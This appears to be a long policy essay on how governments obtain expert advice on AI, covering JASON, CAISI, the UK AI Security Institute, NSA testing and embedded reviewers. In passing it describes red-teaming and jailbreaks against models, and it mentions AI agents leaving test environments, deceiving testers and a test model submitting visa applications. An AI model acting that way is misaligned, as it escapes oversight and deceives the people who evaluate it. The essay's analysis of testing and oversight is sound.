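Deep learning trains a network of simple units in many layers by adjusting millions of numbers until its outputs match a large set of examples. JASON wrote that the main ideas dated from the 1980s and had advanced rapidly after 2010, once researchers had fast graphics chips and large collections of labeled data. Between 2011 and 2015, computers' error rate in describing images fell from 25 percent to about 3 percent, compared with roughly 5 percent for people.

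JASON's main worry was what engineers call the "ilities", such as reliability, maintainability and verifiability. It illustrated the problem with a photograph of a panda that a network identified correctly with 57.7 percent confidence. Researchers calculated which small change to the pixels would push the image fastest toward the label "gibbon" and applied it. The picture looked the same to a person, but the network labeled it a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. A color image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is a point in a space of three million dimensions. JASON argued that a space that large will always contain regions that the network misclassifies, and that nobody can find them all.

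On general intelligence, JASON's answer to the first question was "Generally speaking, no." It saw "no present signs of any corresponding revolution" in that field and advised the Pentagon to spend only modestly on it. It wrote that most computer scientists considered talk of an existential threat from AI "at best uninformed".

| JASON's view in January 2017 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Deep learning is weak on reliability and easy to attack | Still true. Academics found ways around chatbots' safety training in 2023, and a similar weakness led to the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 |
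| Increasingly, only large organizations can do leading research | True. A handful of companies now train almost all frontier models |
| Most models need regular retraining, and the Pentagon's buying process must cope with that | True, and an issue in the Pentagon's court case against Anthropic |
| Policy limits self-driving cars more than technology does | Too optimistic. Waymo did not open a driverless service to the general public until 2020, and only around Phoenix |
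| General AI is not advancing rapidly | Overtaken by general-purpose language models from about 2020 |

The last row concerns the question the Pentagon had asked. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3, trained mainly to predict the next word in a text, could translate, answer questions and write simple programs. JASON had described that kind of training in one paragraph of a section on coping with small data sets. It had also described "attention", the transformer's central mechanism, but only as a way to save computing time on images.

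JASON came close to seeing why such models would improve. It noted that accuracy rose when the network, training data and computing power all grew together, and that computing power set the limit. Doubling the size of both the network and the dataset would quadruple the training time. In 2016 researchers chose networks they could train within two weeks on 8 to 16 graphics chips. JASON considered how designers could make each chip more efficient, but not what would happen if companies bought tens of thousands of chips for one model.

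### Whether better members would have known

Most of the field shared JASON's view of the timing. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), written for members of Congress almost three years later, still reported that experts generally thought general AI was many decades away. JASON also quoted a panel of prominent AI researchers, convened through Stanford University, that had found no imminent threat to humankind. A committee that passes on a field's consensus will repeat the field's mistakes, and no membership rule can wholly prevent that.

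But JASON was more certain than the field. In the spring of 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, and a 10 percent chance within nine. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 percent. The results came out four months after JASON's report, so JASON could not have used them, but it could have asked its briefers for odds. A defense official who reads that there is a one-in-ten chance of such machines by 2025 will plan differently from one who reads that general AI deserves a modest budget.

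The choice of briefers probably made this worse. Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, had said in 2011 that he gave even odds to human-level AI by 2028. If he had briefed JASON, the group might have discounted his view because he had a company to promote, but it would have heard a specialist defend an early date. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who did brief the group, had helped write the research agenda that accompanied the 2015 open letter. But in its passage on existential threats, JASON quoted two supporters of the letter, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, neither of them an AI researcher. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work JASON had drawn on to explain deep learning, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Experts still disagree about that risk, but some of the people who worry about it are clearly well informed.

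Journalists left out what caution JASON had expressed. JASON had relied on a finding that the threat was not imminent, but Motherboard's headline, *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, dropped the time limit. A summary on the website of the Federation of American Scientists suggested that sentient machines might remain fiction forever. JASON had been more open to surprise, writing that the boundary between existing AI and general AI would keep moving. It also wrote that with enough data, deep learning systems might one day discuss what people in a photograph would do next, as current chatbots routinely do.

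### How the Pentagon stopped paying

Two years after the AI study, JASON nearly lost its funding. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, managed the group under a five-year contract with the office of the secretary of defense. Any agency could order a study by adding a task to that contract. Nuclear, intelligence and health officials did so, as did the Census Bureau. JASON produced up to about 15 studies a year.

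The JASON contract expired on March 31, 2019. *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019) reported that officials had begun a competition for its successor the previous November and planned to choose a winner in mid-March. On March 28 they canceled the competition and offered to pay for one study instead. According to the cancellation letter, quoted in Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program*, the Pentagon now needed only one study, so a larger contract did "not make economic sense".

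That reason did not apply to the other agencies, which could no longer order studies. The NNSA, which was trying to commission two, learned of the problem at about the same time as Congress. The research office refused to discuss the decision, and even insiders told Aftergood they did not know the motive. No public record links the cancellation to a report that displeased someone.

JASON survived because it had support elsewhere in government. The NNSA took over the contract for a year. In May a bipartisan group of senators and representatives protested to the Pentagon. Congress then used the annual defense act to make the Pentagon reach a new arrangement with JASON, run by a different office, and told it to consult the group on matters including "existential and technologically-amplified threats". The Pentagon responded by requesting no money for JASON in the 2021 fiscal year. According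 to the Federation of American Scientists, the House added $3 million for overhead, and by December 2020 the group seemed set for relative stability.

JASON is still active, as its March 2026 study of plutonium for the NNSA shows. It is harder to tell from outside how much work the Pentagon now gives it, because most of its reports are classified or otherwise restricted.

The Pentagon had also fallen out with JASON in 2002, when its advanced research agency stopped funding the group after JASON refused to admit members the agency had picked. Other outside advisers have fared worse. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including a board that was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks.

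JASON had many customers in 2019, but they all ordered through one contract, so one office could cut off the rest. The $3 million in overhead made this worse, because it came to $200,000 per study when spread over 15 studies, but a single study would have to cover all of it. An official can therefore get rid of a critic by letting a contract lapse, without disputing the critic's findings or giving a reason.

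Agencies can also withhold the reports they commission, because they own them. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Department of Agriculture refused to release an unclassified 2016 study of ways to estimate crop production, and the Pentagon's advanced research agency withheld an unclassified study called "Counterspace" even after an appeal. If agencies withhold studies like these, they're unlikely to volunteer a report that says their AI policy is failing.

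### The report the White House has requested

The White House has now put a question about AI to its own committee. On October 15, 2026, the Super Intelligence Force agreed to commission a report on AI risk from PCAST. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, lists its three subjects:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, which can serve harmful as well as peaceful ends
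- model control and accountability

The council had not published the report by December 5, 2026. Publication after the Force's deadline of February 12, 2027, would be too late to inform the decisions the report is meant for.

The council is best placed to write about cybersecurity, since several members run companies that defend large networks and there is plenty of public evidence. Biosecurity is harder because the White House named no biologist among the council's first members. Model control is the most awkward subject. Stan reports that the Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. To say who should be responsible for such an incident, the council would have to propose duties for companies that its own members run or invest in.

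PCAST could fill these gaps with specialist panels, as PSAC did. Biologists could write the second part, and people without shares in AI companies could write the third. The Force also plans to consult frontier model developers throughout its work, so the companies will be heard even without seats on the council. Who drafts the report's part on accountability will be a good guide to how much weight that part deserves.

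### Boards inside the military

The armed services still have their own advisers. On July 20, 2026, the Air Force appointed 14 people to its Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the secretary of the Air Force on science and technology. *DAF Names 14 Scientific Advisory Board Members* (Smith, 2026) reports that they come from organizations including Iowa State University, Sandia, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the weapons maker RTX. Several used to hold senior posts at the Aerospace Corporation, Lockheed Martin or Northrop Grumman. They know how to put a new technology into an aircraft or a satellite, so the board is a natural place to ask whether an AI system suits a particular mission. But none of the organizations that Smith names trains frontier AI, which makes the board a poor place to ask what next year's models will do.

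The secretary of the Air Force nominated the members and the secretary of war approved them, whereas JASON chooses its own. The Federation of American Scientists noted in 2020 that this kept political allies off JASON while the Trump administration was putting them on another Pentagon board. But a group that recruits people it already knows may be slow to bring in experts from a new field.

### What an AI counterpart of JASON would need

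A standing group of cleared scientists advising on AI would in effect be a second JASON. It could keep JASON's best features, choosing its own members and drawing most of them from outside government, but the rest of the design would have to change.

Such a group would need people who had recently trained frontier models, and their knowledge would go out of date quickly. By METR's estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic, someone who left the company 18 months ago has missed as much progress as the company used to make in three years. Suppose the group had 40 members, as JASON did in the 1960s, and wanted half of them to have done such work within the past 18 months. Even if each joined on the day they left a company, the group would have to recruit about 13 a year. That seems feasible, since the companies employ thousands of people and part-time service would be a small burden on a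 former employee. Current employees could explain methods to the group without helping to write its findings.

Former employees often still own shares that they can't easily sell. Members could disclose all their holdings and stay out of any study of a single company if they own shares in it or a competitor, since a harsh report on OpenAI could enrich someone who owns part of Anthropic. Studies of the whole industry are harder, because excluding every shareholder would rule out most people with recent experience. A reasonable compromise would let shareholders write the technical chapters and leave the conclusions to members without shares.

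Several companies would have to give the group access on the same written terms. A group that depended on one company would have to worry about offending it, and could not tell whether what it saw there was unusual. METR's spring 2026 review of four companies shows that developers will sometimes agree to this. The White House could encourage companies to agree by making access for the group part of its voluntary framework, though it could not compel a company that refused. The group could at least publish who had refused and what each company had withheld.

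JASON took about six months to get from its first AI briefing to a published report. A new group would do better to meet for two or three weeks at a time throughout the year. It should also date its findings and attach odds to its forecasts, as the General Advisory Committee did for the hydrogen bomb, so that readers can check them later.

Funding is the hardest problem. Congress could pay for the group directly, but in 1995 it closed its own Office of Technology Assessment by cutting off its funds. Private donors could pay, but many of the people rich and interested enough made their money in AI. An endowment would be safer. If it paid out 4 percent a year, $75 million would cover an overhead of $3 million indefinitely, and agencies could then buy studies through separate contracts that no single office controlled. The group would also need the right to publish an unclassified version of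 each report after a fixed delay, and some time to study questions nobody had asked it.

Such a group would be most useful where the government holds the secrets. For example, only people with clearances can check whether the NSA's secret tests pick out the right models for the White House framework. A panel could do this in a few weeks, as five outsiders did when they reviewed the Skipjack cipher, and it wouldn't need any company's permission. Cleared scientists could also judge whether an AI system is reliable enough to help the military interpret warnings of a missile attack. They would need to understand both the warning system and the weaknesses of AI that JASON described in 2017, and few company researchers or generals do.

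A committee of outside scientists would be too slow to judge a model due for release next week, and it would have to spend months inside a company, as METR did at Anthropic, to explain why that company's research was speeding up. It would probably know no more than AI researchers do about when machines will match people at all mental work, but it could tell officials how widely those researchers disagree.

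## Government laboratories and publicly funded institutes

Full-time staff could test a model in the week before its release, provided they had access to it and had already written their tests. Staff at the Cold War laboratories did the same kind of work as the government's suppliers, so they could tell when a supplier was wrong.

Government laboratories could also tell when the government was wrong. In April 1989 an explosion in a gun turret killed 47 sailors on the battleship *Iowa*, and Navy investigators concluded that one of the dead had probably caused it on purpose. Congress's auditors asked Sandia to check. Its engineers had worked with explosives for years and could do more than review the Navy's file. They found that the residue the Navy had taken for a chemical detonator could have had an innocent source, and that ramming the powder bags into the gun too hard could have ignited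 them. In May 1990 a full-scale test produced an explosion. The Navy reopened its inquiry, and in 1991 its senior officer expressed regret to the accused sailor's family. Sandia never proved what caused the accident, but a committee with no laboratory could hardly have learned as much. The Navy also had little power over Sandia, which drew most of its money from the Energy Department.

### What the weapons laboratories know

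Los Alamos and Livermore know far more about nuclear weapons than any AI company, and the law on Restricted Data maintains that gap. This makes it hard for an AI company to find out whether its model reveals anything dangerous, because its staff don't have the right answers to compare with the model's and may not recognize an important detail when they see one.

Anthropic took this problem to the NNSA, the agency that maintains US nuclear warheads, in April 2024. For a year NNSA staff "red teamed" Claude in a secure environment, posing as attackers and trying to get dangerous answers out of it. They used what they learned to write a list of warning signs that separate questions about building a weapon from questions about nuclear power, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic, whose staff turned it into a classifier, a program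 that sorts text into categories as a spam filter does.

The NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations, so they tested the detector on invented questions. Anthropic generated more than 300 of them from examples the NNSA had supplied, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and sent the detector's results to the agency. NNSA staff checked whether each result was correct, Anthropic adjusted the detector, and they repeated the cycle.

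When Anthropic announced the detector on August 21, 2025, it reported that the detector had caught 94.8 percent of the dangerous questions and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. The detector therefore missed 5.2 percent of the dangerous questions, and these misses made up 3.8 percent of all questions, so about 73 percent of the questions (3.8 divided by 5.2) were dangerous. If there were 300 questions, roughly 220 were dangerous and 80 were harmless.

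Eighty harmless questions are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a hundred would have a 45 percent chance of getting through 80 without a mistake. That error rate would matter in real use, because nearly everyone who asks about nuclear weapons is a student, a journalist or merely curious. If 10 of every 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects were real attempts to get help with a weapon, the detector would catch nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless conversations.

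The detector produced false alarms when Anthropic began running it on a share of Claude's traffic. News from the Middle East had made people curious about nuclear weapons, and the detector flagged some of their conversations. Anthropic then added a step that summarizes several flagged conversations together, which gave enough context to recognize them as discussions of current events. The detector also flagged questions from Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running.

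All these results come from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot repeat the test because the NNSA's list is not public. The company also based its test questions on the agency's examples, so these questions probably resemble the warning signs more closely than a careful spy's would. Still, the arrangement solved a problem neither side could have solved alone, and Anthropic planned to share the method with the other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

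### Biology, cybersecurity and loss of control

Nuclear weapons were an easy case for several reasons. The government held the important facts, which change slowly, so the warning signs should stay useful for years. Anthropic loses almost no business by refusing to discuss bomb design. The NNSA also did not need to know how the company trains its models, the information Anthropic guards most closely.

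By contrast, most of what someone would need to grow a dangerous virus is in published papers or known to university and company scientists, and vaccine developers ask many of the same questions as an attacker. A detector would have to examine far more legitimate conversations, and each false alarm might interrupt medical research. Government scientists can contribute more by measuring how much a model helps with practical work. In July 2024, Los Alamos and OpenAI announced a study of how well GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, could help people carry out standard biology laboratory tasks.

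The British government announced £100 million in October 2026 for a separate national AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide the lab with resources worth up to £200 million. If ministers ever ask the lab whether those companies' models are safe, its scientists may be assessing the products of its largest backers.

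In cybersecurity, a request to find flaws in a program can look the same to a model whether it comes from the program's owner or from someone who wants to rob its users. Governments and AI developers each have knowledge that the other needs, and it goes out of date quickly, so the most useful cooperation has been continuous. Anthropic let testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute see the scores that its safeguards gave to each attack, so the testers could tell which attempts were close to succeeding and refine them. Anthropic wrote that single evaluations had value but that sustained collaboration let outside teams find more complex weaknesses. At critical stages, Anthropic and the testers were in contact every day.

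The weapons laboratories have much less to offer on loss of control. They have long experience of preventing accidents with dangerous materials, and some of their habits might carry over, but they have no classified information on why an AI agent leaves its test environment. The best evidence on that is held by the companies where it has happened.

### CAISSI's year

The government set up CAISI's predecessor in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. One of the predecessor's jobs was to bring together the agencies' knowledge. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a group of experts from the Energy, Defense and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health who help test models for national security risks.

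By May 2026 the center had good access to models. On May 5 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Companies often supplied versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so testers could see what a model would do for someone who had bypassed them. It was less clear what the tests measured. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, told Cybersecurity Dive that such assessments "are only as good as the threat models behind them", meaning the testers' assumptions about who might attack and how.

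The center's leadership was much less stable than its access. In April Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lasted less than a week as director. The Washington Post attributed his removal to his past job at a company the administration was fighting, according to Zhang Yaqi of the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall left in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and the director of NIST has filled in since. Zhang also noted that the center played no central part in the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models, and that the White House left it off the published list of agencies in the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse.

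In June, administration officials told the center to stop publishing its findings while they carried out Trump's executive order on AI security. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, among those who gave the instruction. The Journal connected it to fears that people would use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing.

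Cairncross already had a say in running the center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited him and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage it about six months earlier. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The center's budget was still $10 million a year in November, when ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the center's officials had been asked to answer informally to a White House office. By then it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

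Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the AI industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. History partly supports them, since PSAC gained much of its influence from being in the White House. But PSAC's members had other jobs to return to if they annoyed the president, a protection CAISI's officials lack. Two CAISI directors have left in a few months.

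Leaving the center with the Commerce Department would not guarantee its independence either. The department's National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, found that a battery additive named AD-X2 did not work. The manufacturer complained to politicians, and in 1953 Commerce Secretary Sinclair Weeks demanded the resignation of the Bureau's director, Allen Astin. Hundreds of Bureau scientists threatened to leave, and Weeks backed down within months. A National Academy of Sciences committee then reviewed the tests and agreed that the additive was worthless. Astin kept his job partly because outside scientists could examine the Bureau's work. If a company complained today about an evaluation that CAISSI had not published, few people outside the government could defend the evaluation.

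Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, made a different argument for publication in a June 30 letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, reproduced in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He praised the center's public work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for helping American businesses avoid them. In tests the center published in September 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. Budd wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together and CAISI to publish as much as possible.

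His proposal seems sensible. The fear of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold the working details of an attack, but not the 94 percent figure. Publishing is also risky for a center that answers to politicians, as when Lutnick used the DeepSeek report to advertise American AI. Such a center would be easier to believe if it also published its findings about American models.

### The British institute

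The UK AI Security Institute is the closest existing institution to what CAISSI's supporters want. Its budget is £66 million a year, or nearly $90 million, about nine times CAISSI's. It reports having more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of computing. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, so its findings can reach the prime minister quickly.

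The AI Security Institute has also kept publishing. It compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Officials can use this finding without knowing any company's secrets. If a closed model becomes good enough at hacking to worry them, they have perhaps half a year before people can download a similar model whose use no company can monitor.

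Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. They identify its main weakness as its lack of legal power to make a company share a model. When Anthropic refused to share one in September, the institute could not examine it, despite having spent £66 million on skilled testers and computers.

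Parliament could give the institute legal powers, though these might be hard to use against American companies, which could respond by delaying their products in Britain. Companies would also start preparing for the institute as a regulator instead of inviting it in as a partner. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. The institute has at least been able to speak in public. On November 30 its directors posted an open letter on its website, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), while CAISSI's staff were reporting informally and publishing nothing.

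### The NSA as a tester

The American government has given the most important testing job to an intelligence agency, the NSA. Spy agencies and the Commerce Department had disagreed in spring 2026 about who should evaluate models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The June order settled much of the argument in the NSA's favor. The order's text in the Federal Register gives NIST's director a consulting role in designing the process, but does not list him among the officials the NSA's director must consult when deciding which models the framework covers.

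In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that "we want access to all the models". He did not name the companies or say whether any had supplied an unreleased model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) points out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's service, running a copy on government computers, or testing it against classified networks. These give very different amounts of information. An agency that only sends questions to a company's service learns little more than a paying customer does, unless the company removes the safeguards.

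The old laboratories were valuable because their staff did the work themselves, and the NSA's staff likewise break into networks themselves. The New York Times reported that the agency was also experimenting with versions of Anthropic's Mythos, using them to test American military defenses and to assess how well they could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The NSA's staff are therefore likely to notice quickly when a new model is much better at hacking than the last one.

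But this also gives the agency an interest in the result. It wants powerful hacking tools for itself, and an official who judges a model too dangerous for general release may still want it for the agency. That need not bias the test, since finding that a model is good at hacking serves both purposes. But it could affect what the agency tells the public, or how soon it reports a software flaw the model has found, because the flaw is useful for spying until someone fixes it.

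The NSA's position as the government's leading tester has two further weaknesses. In June, the Commerce Department's export controls cut parts of the agency off from Mythos 5, which interrupted its work. And in August the White House told developers that the testing program would leave out open-weight models, though the British findings suggest that these are only months behind on the ability the program is meant to measure.

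### A new institute or an existing laboratory

Congress could pay for a larger testing staff outside the civil service by creating a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) for AI or by giving the work to a national laboratory. Federal rules let an FFRDC see sensitive government and supplier data that ordinary contractors cannot, and in return it may not compete with private firms. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that the government must start rebuilding its own expertise now, much as Bell argued in 1962.

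The main attraction is pay, as it was for the Institute for Defense Analyses, but the government caps the amount it will reimburse for any one contractor employee's pay, at about $670,000 in 2025. That is more than twice the highest federal pay ceiling and a little over a third of the company pay assumed earlier for a senior researcher. The British institute attracted more than 100 technical staff on salaries far below the cap, so an American FFRDC could probably recruit well, though it would still lose many of the people companies want most.

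Money for staff would have to come with money for computing. The British institute warned in July that cheap tests can make a model look less dangerous than it is, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Part of the reason is that a small number of tries can miss a rare success. If a model succeeds at a difficult attack on average once in 50 tries, ten tries have an 18 percent chance of revealing it, while 100 tries have an 87 percent chance. If each try cost $100 in computing and testers made 100 tries at each of 50 tasks, testing one model would cost $500,000, and testing 20 models a year would use up CAISSI's budget.

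An existing laboratory would start with advantages over a new institute. Livermore's El Capitan, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, has more than 40,000 chips suitable for AI, although weapons simulations take priority on it. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Companies have more chips, but testing a model takes far less computing than training one. The laboratories also have secure buildings and thousands of cleared staff, which a new institute would need years to acquire.

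Access to company secrets would still have to be negotiated under either plan, though a laboratory might get a little more because it can offer companies a secure place to put a model. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for the laboratories' scientists to use. Testers with a copy on their own machine can run experiments without the company watching, and the company cannot suddenly change the model.

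The same projects make the laboratories less independent. Anthropic is working with the Energy Department on the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI, and its description of the work suggests that Claude could draw on fifty years of the department's research. Anthropic hopes to expand the partnership across America's research institutions. Laboratory scientists who come to depend on Claude for their own experiments will not want their colleagues in the testing group to provoke a quarrel with Anthropic. A separate FFRDC could refuse such partnerships, but it would depend on its funder, as the Aerospace Corporation depended on the Air Force.

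Industry could pay instead. Zhang reports that after the June withdrawal Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by their fees. Such a body could afford good salaries and would survive a change of president. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA and can overrule it. AI has no such agency, and the companies paying the fees would have a strong influence on the tests.

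Existing laboratories are the better choice for classified work. NNSA staff have already worked with a company on nuclear questions, and the laboratories could run secret tests in biology and hacking sooner than a new body could. General testing of models needs a broader staff and the freedom to publish, so CAISI suits it better, with a contractor to do the hiring. NIST already sponsors an FFRDC for cybersecurity, which the nonprofit MITRE has run since 2014, and officials could copy that arrangement or perhaps extend the contract. A new institute would be worth the trouble if Congress gave it something like the British budget, had at least two departments pay for it, and wrote into law its right to publish unclassified results. With only $10 million, changing the legal form would make little difference.

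### Testing without training

No plausible American institute could afford to train a frontier model. Training one would cost far more than the British institute's whole budget, and the model would be out of date within months. Los Alamos, by contrast, built the weapons its scientists advised on. A government team that only tests models will therefore know less about AI than the weapons laboratories knew about warheads, though still enough to answer many of the questions officials ask.

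A publicly funded institute can compare products across companies, which no company can do impartially, and it can run experiments on people. A team from Britain's AI Security Institute and several universities did both in a study of political persuasion published in *Science* in December 2025. About 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 models. The researchers gave some models that others had built extra training, for a tiny fraction of what those models had cost. This made them up to 51 percent more persuasive, while tailoring the arguments to each person made little difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

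Testers can do still more with open-weight models, because they can examine the weights. A government team can find out how much it would cost to remove a model's safeguards, or train a small model in two ways and compare the results. But some abilities appear only at large scale. In 2017 a laboratory with a few dozen chips could have reproduced almost everything that JASON described and still had no warning of GPT-3.

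A finished model also provides limited evidence of how it was trained. Sandia's engineers could experiment with the kind of powder bag that had exploded on the *Iowa*, and they understood how it was made. A government team that catches a model deceiving its testers can show that the deception happened and measure how often. To learn why, the team would usually need the company's training data, earlier versions of the model, and help from the people who trained it.

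## Outside reviewers working inside AI companies

The outside scientists of JASON got that kind of help in 1995, when they studied whether the United States could keep its nuclear warheads reliable without exploding any. Four of the study's fourteen authors had spent much of their careers designing or engineering those warheads.

### The 1995 study of nuclear testing

The United States had not tested a nuclear weapon since September 1992, and President Clinton had promised to seek a treaty banning tests. His officials disagreed about whether the treaty should ban every explosion. Some wanted to keep the right to "hydronuclear" tests, which release about as much energy as a few pounds of high explosive. The Pentagon wanted to allow explosions equivalent to up to about 500 tons of TNT. The Energy Department, which owned the weapons laboratories, asked JASON how much small tests would add to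 confidence in the weapons.

The laboratories had a stake in whether testing continued because it was central to their designers' work. In 1987 George Miller, an associate director of Livermore, sent Congress the laboratory's case for more tests, which he thought necessary for reliability and for "other very important reasons". Ray Kidder, another Livermore physicist, told the same congressmen that proven designs could stay reliable without tests. By 1995 the laboratories also had a reason to accept a test ban, since the government was planning an expensive program of computing and experiments, called stockpile stewardship, to replace testing.

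JASON had its own ties to the department. The physicist Sidney Drell, who chaired the study, was deputy director of a Stanford laboratory that the department funded. Greg Mello (1995), in *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers*, had already complained that JASON was too close to the department to judge the stewardship program, and pointed out that the department had not asked JASON which of the program's projects were essential or worth their cost. He was right that a sponsor can protect a program by asking a narrow question, but in the testing study the department asked the question on which the laboratories and the supporters of a ban disagreed.

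The four veterans were John Kammerdiener and John Richter of Los Alamos, Seymour Sack of Livermore and Robert Peurifoy of Sandia. They worked with academics including Dyson and Garwin, and all had clearance to see the test data. *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995) reviewed the evidence for each type of weapon the government planned to keep. The designers knew how the weapons had behaved in tests and where their margins were thin. The academics, who had no careers in weapon design to defend, could ask them why they trusted a particular result.

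Much of the argument depended on boosting. The first stage of a modern warhead contains a little deuterium and tritium gas inside its plutonium. When the plutonium begins to fission, the gas fuses and releases neutrons that make much more of the plutonium fission. An explosion too small to ignite the gas therefore reveals little about whether the weapon will work. To reduce the yield to a few pounds, engineers would also have to remove much of the plutonium, so they would be testing a different device. A 500-ton test could show the gas igniting, but its main use would be to check parts remade years later. The United States would therefore gain much from such tests only if it could continue them indefinitely.

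Drell and colleagues concluded that the country could have high confidence in its weapons, based on more than 1,000 past tests, about 150 of them on modern types. They found that tests below the level needed for boosting had limited value. They advised the government to fund stewardship steadily, to increase the weapons' margins during routine maintenance, and not to keep improving the designs. They judged a permanent test ban acceptable if the treaty let a country withdraw when its supreme national interests required it.

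The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* objected that a panel Drell chaired in 1990 had concluded that tests were needed. The objection is fair, but the two groups studied different questions. The 1990 panel examined how to make weapons safer, partly through new designs, whereas JASON assumed in 1995 that the United States would not develop new designs.

JASON's summary was dated August 3. The next day a senator quoted it out of context to support spending $50 million on hydronuclear tests. The Energy Department released the full summary, which allowed Drell to dispute the senator's reading. Senators were still arguing in September about whether the study supported the tests (Congressional Record, 1995).

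On August 11, Clinton announced that the United States would seek a ban on explosions of any size. The timing suggests that the study mattered, but Clinton also cited assurances from the energy secretary and the laboratory directors, whose laboratories could expect money for stewardship. The laboratories kept much of their work because a test ban does not stop a country from maintaining or even improving its weapons, as the Arms Control Association's *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing* explains. Clinton signed the treaty in 1996, and the Senate rejected it in 1999.

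Clinton also decided in advance how to respond if the weapons developed problems. The secretaries of defense and energy would have to certify the weapons every year, on the advice of the laboratory directors and others. If they could not certify a type vital to deterrence, the president would be prepared, after consulting Congress, to withdraw from the treaty and resume testing.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

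In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded reviewers on an ongoing basis. These are outside experts with access comparable to that of the company's staff. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on September 12. The White House safety accord that both companies signed that month also included a promise to work with independent outside evaluators.

On October 15, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started work. Its six members use the company's equipment, offices and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes the results. Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require METR to remove some sensitive information. Anthropic says independent evaluators must hold no shares in the company and must not depend on it for money. METR, which is funded mainly by donations, took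 no payment for the assessment it published in November.

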